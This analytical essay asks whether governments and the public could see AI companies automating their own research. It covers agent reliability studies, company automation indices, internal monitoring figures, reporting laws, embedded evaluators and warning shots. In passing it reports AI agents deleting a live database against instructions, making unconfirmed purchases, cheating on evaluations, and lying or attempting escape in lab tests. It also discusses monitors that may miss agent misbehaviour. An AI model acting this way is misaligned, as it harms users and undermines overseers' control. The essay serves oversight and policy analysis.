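Most studies of AI research agents use tasks that a program can score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder task, writing a research paper. The researchers took the questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. For each paper, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate credits for running experiments and full internet access. The original authors graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. One received 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

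The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical fault they met, including a set of rented machines that kept crashing because of a missing directory. Most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the agents lacked judgement. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and weak tests, and spent less than half of their budget for model use.

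These results complicate Cotra's argument because the agents could often notice their errors but not correct them. Kirgis and colleagues had told them to have other AI systems review their drafts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. One agent tried six statistics for detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. When all six failed, it concluded that the model's internal workings offered no advantage. Its AI reviewer objected that six failures could not establish this, which was also the human author's main complaint. The agent responded to such criticism by narrowing its claims and adding caveats, but it needed to start again.

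The share of errors an agent repairs is the share it notices multiplied by the share of those it then fixes. An agent that noticed 95% of its errors but fixed only half of those would have a *c* of about 0.48, and its workable chain would be less than twice as long as with no checking. The agents repaired almost all the errors that produced an error message, but almost none that required them to give up a bad idea. Errors of the second kind also recurred in every run, and Kirgis and colleagues found nearly all the same failures when they repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from a different company. Having one company's model check another's would therefore be a less useful safeguard than it sounds.

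The same study also gives a reason to expect faster progress. If AI reviewers can recognise good research before AI agents can produce it, companies could use the reviewers' verdicts to check agents' research judgement and train them to improve it. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility, but both papers in the study were bad, so they could not tell whether the reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected anything. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents relied too heavily on its recommendations. An agent trained on such lenient reviews would learn to write papers the tool accepts, even if the research is bad.

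Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written them, and they had already answered the same questions their own way. Newer models have since surpassed the ones tested. A larger uncertainty, which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, is how much of the work at frontier companies is open-ended. Much of it may consist of raising well-defined scores, which agents already do well. If so, an agent that could never get a paper into NeurIPS might still do most of the work of building its successor.

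METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that progress can speed up well before reliability problems are solved. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the near-doubling in Anthropic's pace, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to twelve times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence and noted that speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the company by the same amount. In a post included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

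So unreliability has been a partial brake, keeping people in the loop without stopping the pace from rising. Infobae also reports METR's caveat that its index measures easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. The doubling may have been greatest in work where unreliable agents do the least harm.

### Three paths and what outsiders would see

Reliability could rise along with capability, lag behind and slow the loop for years, or lag and then catch up at once. Outsiders would get quite different warnings:

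| Stage inside the company | Reliability rises with capability | Reliability lags and slows the loop | Reliability lags, then catches up at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does research tasks of a few hours | Unattended services for short jobs go on sale | Programmers use AI heavily, but few services run unattended | No visible difference from a lasting lag |
| AI does research tasks of a few weeks | Unattended services take on jobs of several days, and employers notice | Test scores keep rising, while companies still employ many people to check AI's work | No visible difference from a lasting lag |
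| AI does all the research | Several years of increasingly dependable products have come first | This stage arrives late, after a long period of partial automation | Dependable agents for many jobs appear within one or two releases, or stay inside the company |

If reliability rises with capability, ordinary products are a fair guide to what AI can do, and the public gets some notice of each stage from the one before. METR's early data fit this picture best, because the length of tasks AI could complete doubled at nearly the same rate whether measured at 50% or 80% reliability. The Princeton finding that large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability is the hardest to reconcile with it.

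A lasting lag in reliability would be the easiest outcome for governments to manage, because the need for human review would prolong the stages before full automation, when there is most time to respond. It is also the easiest to misread, because people who have seen five years of unreliable agents will probably expect a sixth, and a lag that was about to end suddenly would look exactly the same until it did.

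Cotra thinks a catch-up could happen all at once, partly because a general, flexible system is what the companies most want. She suggested they might get there by building unreliable agents, adding robust error checking, and training them across as many fields as possible to notice and correct their own mistakes. As evidence against a sudden catch-up, Narayanan noted that models trained to reason had improved in fields with clear right answers but much less elsewhere, so their abilities seemed to be getting more uneven.

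Mathematics is the closest thing to a precedent. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes Patel as recalling that in 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. Three years later, by his account, a model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. He thinks AI research resembles this kind of mathematics because persistence and a very large capacity for work can turn up many easy gains that people have missed. The comparison is limited, though, because a computer can fully check a formal proof but no program can check whether a research direction is worth a year's work. Three years is also long enough for a government to act, if it had been watching the trend in mathematics rather than the arithmetic mistakes.

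It is still unclear how far the precedent extends. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. So far, reliability seems to be catching up in work that a program can check and lagging in work that needs judgement. A sudden change therefore seems most likely in the parts of AI research that are scored automatically, which outsiders rarely see.

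Tracking how often people have to intervene would help show whether reliability will keep lagging or is about to catch up. If agents needed help on half of their day-long tasks in one quarter and a tenth in the next, people would be playing a smaller part in the work, however the products looked. OpenAI has published figures of this kind, but it did so voluntarily.

### Whether better reliability would remove the warnings

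Unreliable AI regularly fails in small, public ways. Rabanser and colleagues list several examples, including a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that bought something without the user's confirmation. Such incidents do limited harm, and people learn from them not to give AI agents too much authority.

Cotra and Narayanan both value this kind of early experience. Narayanan compares it to building up an immune system. He worries that safeguards that prevent every small failure could themselves fail suddenly, leaving people unprepared for a severe one. Cotra would prefer AI that needs a lot of real-world data, because the main harms would then appear in smaller forms and people would have many chances to respond. Neither argues that more reliable AI would remove these warnings, but that is a fairly direct inference from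 their views.

Suppose AI agents do a million jobs a day, 1% go wrong, and one failure in a thousand is bad enough to make the news. There would be ten such stories a day. If the agents became a hundred times more reliable, there would be one every ten days. But people would give dependable agents far more work, and a hundred times as many jobs could bring the number back to ten a day. People would also trust those agents with more money and more important systems, so the remaining failures would tend to be larger. There might still be warnings, but fewer would come from failures that did little harm.

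Fewer failures are good if the agents are doing what people want, but they would also make it harder to catch an AI that pursues something its developers did not intend. If the AI's plan takes 20 steps and it gets each one right 95% of the time, it will make at least one mistake in about 64% of attempts, and some of those attempts will leave traces that people notice. At 99.5% per step, it will make a mistake in about 10% of attempts.

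If agents also became better at following rules and limiting damage, the danger itself would shrink. But agents could learn to finish long tasks before they learned to respect limits. The small failures that could warn the public would then disappear while the larger risk remained.

Deliberate tests could replace some of the accidental warnings. Narayanan wants regular contests like the Cyber Grand Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, in which automated systems attacked and defended computers without human help. It ended in 2016, and as far as he knows nobody has repeated it. Such a contest could show, before anyone was hurt, whether attackers were gaining an advantage over defenders, but it would cover only the systems that companies agreed to enter.

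## Whether outsiders could see the stages

A public contest would show only what the entered systems can do, and a company does not have to enter the system that does its research. If it keeps that system for internal use, its research could speed up a great deal without any change to its products, and most of the evidence would stay in the company's own records.

The system a company uses internally may also differ from the one it sells. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and can let internal systems edit their code or launch training runs. A test of the public version would not reveal what an internal version with those permissions could do.

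Outsiders know to look at a model when a company releases it, but use inside the company may have no clear starting date. Staff might retrain a model on the company's own code in February, connect it to other AI systems in March and depend on it by April, without anyone ever deciding to deploy it. Kwon and Casper contrast internal AI use with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicine, where companies submit detailed trial plans before testing a drug.

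In the scenario *AI 2027*, the public is months behind the systems that companies have internally. Kokotajlo and his co-authors warn that once AI automated AI research, a few months would become a huge gap in capability. In their story, a company declares its new model too dangerous to release, which suits the company because it wants the model for its own research. Outside the company, only a few dozen American officials and some Chinese spies know what the model can do. The scenario is fiction, but METR's October assessment of Anthropic included three models that the public could not use.

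### What outsiders can measure for themselves

Public tests of AI stop being informative once the best systems get nearly everything right. AI now takes only months to master tests that researchers expected to stay hard for years, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 2* (2026). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by people, estimates that AI often reaches the ceiling of leading tests within two years.

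When a test score is close to its maximum, even fast progress barely changes it. In the earlier example of a test whose score climbs from 2% to 98% in a year, three more months of equally fast progress would raise it only to 99.75%. On a test with 50 problems, that is less than one extra problem, so outsiders couldn't tell from the score whether progress had continued, stopped or doubled.

METR trusts its time horizons only up to 16 hours, and they also depend on how it scores runs in which the model cheats. Different ways of scoring those runs gave three very different horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that gets the right answer by breaking the rules has shown some ability, but perhaps not the one METR wanted to measure.

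Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that most tests of AI's ability to do AI research cover software engineering and leave out other parts of research, such as deciding which ideas to pursue. Rising scores can therefore show that automation is getting closer without showing how far away it is.

Outsiders can also track computing power, revenue and the use of AI products. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 1* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models or how long they trained them, but researchers can still estimate the computing power used. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude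 writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's Claude Code accounts for 4.5% of all public code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Todd also watches the price of computing power, which should rise if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips.

These figures track the AI business better than AI research. Revenue and public code come mostly from customers, and chip prices may rise because more people want to use AI. A data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips serve customers or run automated research. If a company moved half its chips from customers to research, its revenue might stall just as its research sped up.

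One estimate in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* comes closer to measuring how much AI helps with AI research. As of October 2026, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the trend can't last long. The estimate also tracks how much the researchers use AI, which may grow much faster than how much it helps them.

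### What companies report about their own research

The most direct evidence comes from the companies themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this evidence as "patchy, voluntary releases". Sarma and colleagues think outsiders' attempts to infer the degree of automation from indirect signs would be far less reliable than standard monitoring inside the companies.

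Anthropic's index of research automation is an unusually detailed attempt at such monitoring. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses Epoch AI's six-level scale, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated its research using internal records such as Slack messages. It put under 1% of that research at AL4 in February 2026 and 26% in August, and found no area at AL5.

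The 26% depends heavily on where Anthropic draws the line between AL3 and AL4, because more than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3. Sarma and colleagues suggest that if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, governments should rethink any plans that assume slow progress. Anthropic had already passed that threshold if AL3 counts as substantial automation, but not if only AL4 counts. The rating method is also uncertain. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that letting AI rate AI's work is risky.

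OpenAI bases its claim to have an automated "research intern" on a different measure, the kinds of task its agents complete under human direction. Nobody can convert one company's measure into the other's, so outsiders can't tell which company has automated more of its research.

Even figures from one company can be hard to compare. In January 2026 Kwon and Casper cited a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. For May 2026, Anthropic put AI's share of its approved code at over 80%. Read as one series, these figures would imply that AI's role had shrunk, though every other sign suggests that it grew. The Next Web's headline on Anthropic's June report gave the share as 80%, while The Decoder's article on the same report was titled *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

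Anthropic also publishes figures on how it monitors its AI agents. In August, about 30,000 of them were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. According to Mint, an automatic monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or some 21,000. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reached a person. The low rate of blocked decisions could mean that the agents behaved well, or that the monitor missed most of what they did wrong. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing what share of misbehavior the monitor catches.

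The figures on speed are the hardest to reconcile. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. But according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August 2026 risk report that it did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. In October, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate.

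All three could be true. Engineers can write code four times as fast while their experiments take as long as before. METR compared two periods, and Anthropic compared its research with an imagined version done without AI. But a minister who saw only the engineers' figure would be much more alarmed than one who saw only the risk report.

Researchers also disagree about how much a gain in productivity speeds up overall progress. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one Anthropic had observed. The post's author is very sceptical of this estimate and guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. If the fourfold figure were right, Anthropic would need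 another tenfold gain by its own estimate, but only another 25% by the author's.

Staff surveys are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the conclusion about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and did not think the report adequately supported it. METR objected to the size of the staff survey and the framing of its questions, and noted that its own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to similar questions. It added that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

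### Indicators that would tell outsiders more

In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed 14 indicators covering how much of the research AI does, how fast AI progresses and whether people still oversee the work. The last depends on what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. A company can widen the gap by cutting back on review or by letting AI produce more code than its reviewers can read. The Next Web reports that human review of code had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

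Six of the indicators show what companies could report and how each could mislead:

| Indicator | What it could reveal | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power as a share of research spending | AI is replacing paid researchers | Dearer chips and larger training runs also raise it |
| How the company divides its computing power | Chips are moving to AI systems that do research | The company decides what counts as research |
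| How researchers spend their time | People are checking AI's work more and doing less themselves | Less time on checks could mean better AI or neglect |
| What AI may do without human approval | How much authority people have handed over | Staff may not follow the written rules |
| Defects in AI's work, by level of review | Which mistakes reviewers miss | It leaves out defects that nobody ever finds |
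| Attempts by AI to subvert research | How much oversight the work needs | Better detection also raises the count |

Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend reading several indicators together because each one can mislead. They would be very concerned if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work increased.

They also propose testing oversight directly. A company would tell an AI system to sabotage experiments or plant hidden flaws in a sealed-off copy of its research environment, then count how many attempts its safeguards caught. The result would help outsiders interpret Anthropic's one blocked decision in 47,000, though it wouldn't show how often AI misbehaves when nobody has told it to.

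Companies may not want competitors to see some of these figures, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies report them to governments confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect secrets, but they could hide a sharp acceleration at a single company, which is the most important case.

In September Chan and colleagues proposed reporting rules that would go further. Companies would disclose how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour. Economists need this breakdown to estimate whether the loop can sustain itself. Companies would also report how they decide to widen their internal use of AI and what goes wrong when they do. But regulators would still be looking for the onset of something that Chan and colleagues concede has no precise definition.

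*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) makes this objection, arguing that most such indicators lag behind events and that no particular value shows that a company has automated too much. Companies that publish these indicators have not named a value at which they would limit automation. Better data would therefore more readily help governments see what is happening than agree on what it means.

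### What companies must tell regulators

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed that December and takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers of frontier models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must review these assessments when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice, which spells out duties under the AI Act, must assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release.

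Kwon and Casper compared the rules as they stood in January 2026:

| | California | New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine information about internal systems | Confidential risk summary every quarter | Confidential risk summary every quarter | General description of safety procedures, with a detailed report only when a model goes on the market |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report at any point in a model's life |
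| Who judges whether a model has changed enough to require an update | The company | The company | The company |
| Independent check on the company's account | None | None | None for routine reports |

Neither American law defines "extensively", so a company could argue that a model half its researchers use every day is still an experiment. The EU's AI Act seems to cover systems that a company uses internally, but it exempts those built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think a company that uses AI to develop commercial models should not qualify for that exemption, though nobody has tested the question.

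The rules also suit products released in distinct versions better than systems that change every week. If a company retrains an internal model daily and considers each change minor, it may never have to report the combined effect as a change. The quarterly summary would eventually cover the model, but it would give regulators the company's description of the risk without the test results behind it. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report, it had a significant problem with the way Anthropic summarised its evidence. A regulator with only a few paragraphs might not have noticed that the conclusion lacked support.

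Kwon and Casper also identify a circular problem. Regulators who want a company's records need to know which company and which system to ask about, but they have no reason to ask about a system that never leaves the company. New York partly solves this by making large developers register with the state every two years, so officials will know who the developers are but not which systems they are running. California has no register, but it protects employees who handle the risk of serious incidents if they report a danger. New York's act has no such protection.

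### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to the idea, and OpenAI promised to match it. Within a week, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture would lead the work. The evaluators are to have about as much access as an employee. They can observe models during training, follow decisions about how to use them and question staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on such work over five years.

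This would give someone outside the company's chain of command a view of internal systems before release, which no benchmark or quarterly summary provides. Everyone else would learn less. Anthropic admits that no standards exist for what evaluators may see or how they should report their findings. An evaluator also has a reason to be lenient if it depends on the company for its fees. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, Accenture partner for independent frontier AI evaluation*, though it wants governments or a shared fund to take over the payments in the long run.

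Chan and colleagues mention two American precedents, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors and the agency that supervises national banks. In both cases the inspectors answer to the government, and their agency can order a company to change what it is doing. The September arrangement lacks both features, so Accenture's evaluators can tell people about a problem but can't make Anthropic fix it.

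At the time of the announcement, Anthropic was also discussing a pilot in which METR would pay for its own work. METR's assessment the next month showed a limit of such access, because Anthropic's redactions meant that readers had to take much of METR's judgement on trust.

In the same week as the Accenture announcement, OpenAI released six accounts of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models and promised to publish more regularly, according to CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation*. These accounts are useful, but a company's own account of an incident can't replace an outsider's.

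### The case that outsiders already see enough

Much of what happens inside AI companies gets out, partly because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind the best closed ones. Chan and colleagues cite research from May 2026 that puts the lag at four months. Even if a company kept quiet about a new ability, outsiders could expect to study something similar before long. Stanford HAI reports that in March 2026 the best closed model led the best open one by only 3.3% in a ranking based on people's votes, though the lead was up from 0.5% in August 2024.

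Employees also speak publicly, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic co-wrote the September paper that urges governments to find out more about what companies like theirs are doing. Large data centres are hard to hide, and several of the year's worst incidents became public. By the end of October 2026, anyone who followed the subject could know roughly how much of the research at Anthropic was done by AI and how much faster the company's models were improving. AI research is therefore less opaque than the strongest versions of the argument imply.

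This case is persuasive about 2026, but it gets weaker as progress speeds up. Under the growth model of full automation described earlier, a model four months behind the frontier would have software a little over half as good when full automation began. Seventeen months later, a model still only four months behind would have software about one-twentieth as good. People would learn little from testing it about the systems the leading company was then using internally. The lag would probably also grow, since a developer without millions of automated researchers would struggle to keep up with one that had them. Researchers who measure the lag can include only closed models they can test, so their estimates leave out any months a model spends in internal use first.

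Companies may also stop disclosing results voluntarily when the information is most needed. They publish strong results because these attract customers and recruits. But Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that some results could alarm the public, such as a finding that AI does research better alone than with human help. A company that expected regulators to respond would have a reason to stop publishing just as its figures became worrying. To their credit, OpenAI and Anthropic have so far published figures that invite scrutiny, but governments can't rely on them to continue.

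### Which conditions each signal meets

Measured against the five conditions for a checkpoint, the signals available in late 2026 compare as follows:

| Signal | Does it track a real stage? | Can outsiders see it? | Can they tell what it means? | Does it leave time? | What could they do with it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests and time horizons | Yes, until they reach their ceiling | Yes, mostly after release | Partly | Less as progress speeds up | Prepare defences |
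| Revenue and data centres | Only indirectly | Yes | Poorly | Yes for new data centres, which take years to build | Control large-scale computing power |
| Companies' own indicators | Yes | Only if the company publishes them | Partly, without common definitions | Probably, if companies publish promptly | Demand an outside review |
| Quarterly reports to regulators | Yes | Regulators only | Poorly, from summaries alone | Up to three months less | Alert other agencies |
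| Embedded evaluators | Yes | The evaluators, and others only if told | Better than with any other signal | The most | Little, unless a regulator can act on their findings |
| Open-weight models | Yes, but months late | Yes | Yes, since anyone can test them | Little in a fast explosion | Strengthen defences before attackers catch up |
| Staff statements and incidents | Sometimes | Irregularly | People dispute them | Unpredictable | Open an investigation |

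No signal passes every test. The signals anyone can see tend to come late or reveal little about research, while the early and informative ones are available only to people a company has given access. The public therefore mostly can't see the stages during the months when a model is in internal use. Governments can see somewhat more, but they still depend on what companies choose to put in a summary.

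Embedded evaluators come closest to filling the gap, mainly because they can follow a training run and raise a concern before the model has done any research. People who rely on public tests must wait until the model is on sale, by which time it may already have helped to build its successor. To act on the evaluators' earlier warnings, a government would need a legal right to hear from them directly, without the company's permission.

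## Whether change in small steps gives anyone a reason to act

Suppose a government won that right and evaluators sent it accurate figures every month. Each report would show AI doing slightly more of the research than the month before. Officials would still have to decide which report justified action, and they might never receive one that clearly did.

The argument that AI progress is too gradual to produce checkpoints has three premises:

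1. Each step is small compared with the level people have already accepted.
2. People take costly measures only when a new level is much worse than the accepted one.
3. If a level passes without a response, people come to accept it and compare the next step with it.

If all three hold throughout, AI could go from today's systems to superintelligence without anyone ever deciding that it should. Similarly, if a landlord raises the rent by 1% a month, no single increase is worth moving out over, yet after five years the rent is 82% higher. People can be expected to behave this way, but that doesn't make it sensible. A tenant who had decided at the start how much they could afford would have left when the rent passed that amount.

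### The last step or a fixed standard

Capability has grown in small steps, but people mostly notice releases and test scores, which can jump. The argument also depends on every response being expensive. Halting frontier training would be expensive, but a duty to report isn't, and a small step in capability can justify a small measure. California and New York passed their reporting laws without an AI disaster to prompt them. Small measures can also add up, if governments adopt them fast enough.

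Most depends on whether people really reset their standard after each step. Suppose that danger rises by *s* points a month, and that each month people get used to a fraction *a* of the difference between the current level and the level they consider normal. That difference then settles at

gap = s / a

If danger rises by one point a month, and each month people get used to a tenth of the gap between the current danger and the level they consider normal, that gap never exceeds ten points. A public that would demand action only when the gap reached 12 points would therefore never demand it. If people didn't get used to the danger at all, the gap would reach 12 points in a year.

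The formula also implies that acceleration can alarm people. If danger began to rise by two points a month, the gap would pass 12 in the third month. But a government might have to act well before the fastest part of an intelligence explosion, when progress could still be too gradual to alarm anyone. By the time people were alarmed, progress could be too fast for them to respond.

People sometimes hold to fixed standards, such as speed limits and legal limits on pollution. But there are also signs that people reset their standards, as the argument implies. Drones that dropped tear gas in 2018 and 2024 caused regional outrage but no lasting response. When Ukraine captured a position using only unmanned machines in April 2026, the news mostly interested people who follow the defence industry.

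*If Anyone Builds It* says that around 2010 people argued that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. By August 2025 AI systems had done both in laboratory tests, and most people weren't concerned. They had some reason not to be, because the systems misbehaved only some of the time and in contrived situations. The worry is that people will react the same way to a slightly more determined attempt, and then to a slightly more competent one, because such attempts will already be familiar.

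Harm may also not grow in proportion to capability. *If Anyone Builds It* says that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. If that is right, a public that watches for damage could keep its standard fixed and still see no harm that exceeded it until very late.

### Smoke under the door

In his fire-alarm argument, Yudkowsky gives a different reason for inaction: people look to one another to find out whether to worry. He took this from a famous social psychology experiment, reported in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latane and Darley, 1968). Smoke began to enter a room while students were filling out a questionnaire. Some students were alone, some were in groups of three, and some sat with two actors who had been told to look unconcerned.

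According to *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, 75% of the students who were alone responded, but only 10% of those who sat with the actors did. In five of the eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. If each of those students had decided independently and been as likely to respond as a student alone, someone would have reported the smoke in about 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³), rather than the 38% in which someone did.

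The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Each student is worried but tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, so they all take each other's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. A fire alarm breaks this pattern because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it too.

Yudkowsky concludes that AI will produce many warning signs but no clear signal to act, because every sign will be open to argument. He adds that even leading experts can't be relied on to recognise the last few years before a breakthrough. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. People outside the leading project know even less. The *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) from MIRI, his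 research institute, quotes him as saying that those who wait for agreement will act too late to help much in the best case, and after it is essentially over in the average case.

Wright and Fermi were chosen as examples because they were wrong, and neither had a trend like METR's time horizons to extrapolate. Still, their errors show that not seeing how to build a technology is poor evidence that it is far away.

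The experiment shows only that people facing an ambiguous danger can take each other's calm as evidence of safety, and that this can stop a whole group from acting. People sometimes use it to support broader claims. Eight groups is a small sample, though Yudkowsky says he has read many replications and variations and that the effect is blatant.

Unlike the students, who had no assigned duty to deal with smoke, a government can make an agency responsible for AI and give it a procedure to follow. But students who reported smoke risked only embarrassment, while a country that restricts AI could lose money and military advantage. A minister might therefore decide against restrictions even knowing that every colleague was worried. Many people who worry about AI have said so loudly for years, and many others sincerely disagree with them. An alarm helps people who are hiding the same fear, but it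 doesn't settle a disagreement or remove a conflict of interest.

Later research on bystanders is more encouraging. For half a century, experiments had tested whether each person becomes less likely to help when others are present. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019), in *Would I be helped?*, used security-camera footage of real public conflicts in several countries to see whether anyone helps at all. At least one bystander stepped in nine times out of ten (PsyPost, *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10*). The researchers counted even a calming touch as stepping in, and some of the bystanders had probably been drinking. A fight is much easier to recognise as an emergency than smoke from a vent. One person can often break up a fight, but a single country that restrained its own AI companies might not achieve much if the others carried on.

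A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's post makes perhaps the most useful objection. People obey fire alarms partly because schools have drilled them since childhood. A fairly arbitrary milestone in AI might therefore work as an alarm if governments had rehearsed their response to it.

### Milestones that came and went

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed what is now called the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. AISafety.info lists passing the test, along with chess, Go, art and driving, as feats that many people had proposed as signs of imminent AGI. AI has since managed all of them, but few people took any of them as such a sign.

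The Turing test was a poor trigger for a policy response. Its supporters had never agreed on who should judge, how long the conversation should last or how often the machine had to win, so there was no particular day when AI passed. No government had said what it would do once that happened. By the time machines could hold a convincing conversation, people were using them every day and could see their mistakes.

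People may have been right to change their minds about what the test meant, as they had about chess after Deep Blue. Yudkowsky, by contrast, took the Go program AlphaGo's 2016 victory as a sign that fairly general methods went further than he had expected. But he admitted that neither he nor anyone else knew whether it meant that AGI was ten years away. An honest correction and a convenient excuse look the same afterwards, because in both cases people say that the task turned out not to need real intelligence.

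Asking people to commit themselves beforehand would help tell the two apart. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that unloads a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named Winograd schemas, sentences in which working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense. AI was then getting 50 to 60% of these right, and the researcher predicted that it would not reach 80 to 90%. A few months later, a new method reached about 70%, which was still below the predicted limit but much closer to it than the panel's relaxed tone about AGI had suggested.

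There is little other evidence on how expert standards have moved. Yudkowsky cites a 2017 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Researchers asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance within 121 years. Those asked the same question about every task gave 44 years. He thinks the answers differed because the researchers had no real estimate and produced one when asked. A commenter suggested that the first group had already given dates for a series of individual jobs, then chose a later date for all occupations to stay consistent. On either explanation, opinions that shift by 77 years with the wording can't serve as a fixed standard.

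The evidence about the public is little more than anecdote. In 2017, Yudkowsky attributed to sceptical scientists the criterion that an AI should seem "pretty smart in interaction and conversation". A reader later commented that ChatGPT did seem smart in that way, and asked whether it was therefore an AGI or the impression was wrong. Another reader had proposed asking researchers what their personal fire alarm would be and following up when it happened. This would produce much better evidence than people's memories of what used to sound impressive.

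### What a warning shot would need

Since milestones alone have not prompted action, many people place their hopes in a harmful event. A framework from advocates of a halt to AI development lists eight things that such an event would need:

- It is likely to happen.
- It happens early enough for a response to work.
- It makes a strong impression.
- It is sudden enough for people to experience it as a single moment.
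- It surprises them.
- They believe that AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
- It turns them against further AI development.
- A workable policy, with well-placed supporters, is ready.

A pandemic that someone started with AI's help would certainly get public attention, but AI's role would be hard to prove. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and showing that a chatbot had helped would be even harder. The developer might not have kept the conversation, or might prefer not to reveal it. Governments would also want AI to help find a vaccine, so the disaster could speed up AI development.

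An attack on vital services would probably be easier to trace. The public reaction would depend more on the disruption than on the attackers' technical skill. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which then shut its pipeline. Drivers queued for petrol and panic-bought it, and the White House became involved, although the attackers had damaged nothing physical. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but it made little lasting impression outside the security world. Neither attack involved modern AI agents. If one did, people would probably demand more AI for defence. Anthropic itself argued for using AI in defence in 2025, after it disclosed that attackers had used Claude to run most of a hacking campaign.

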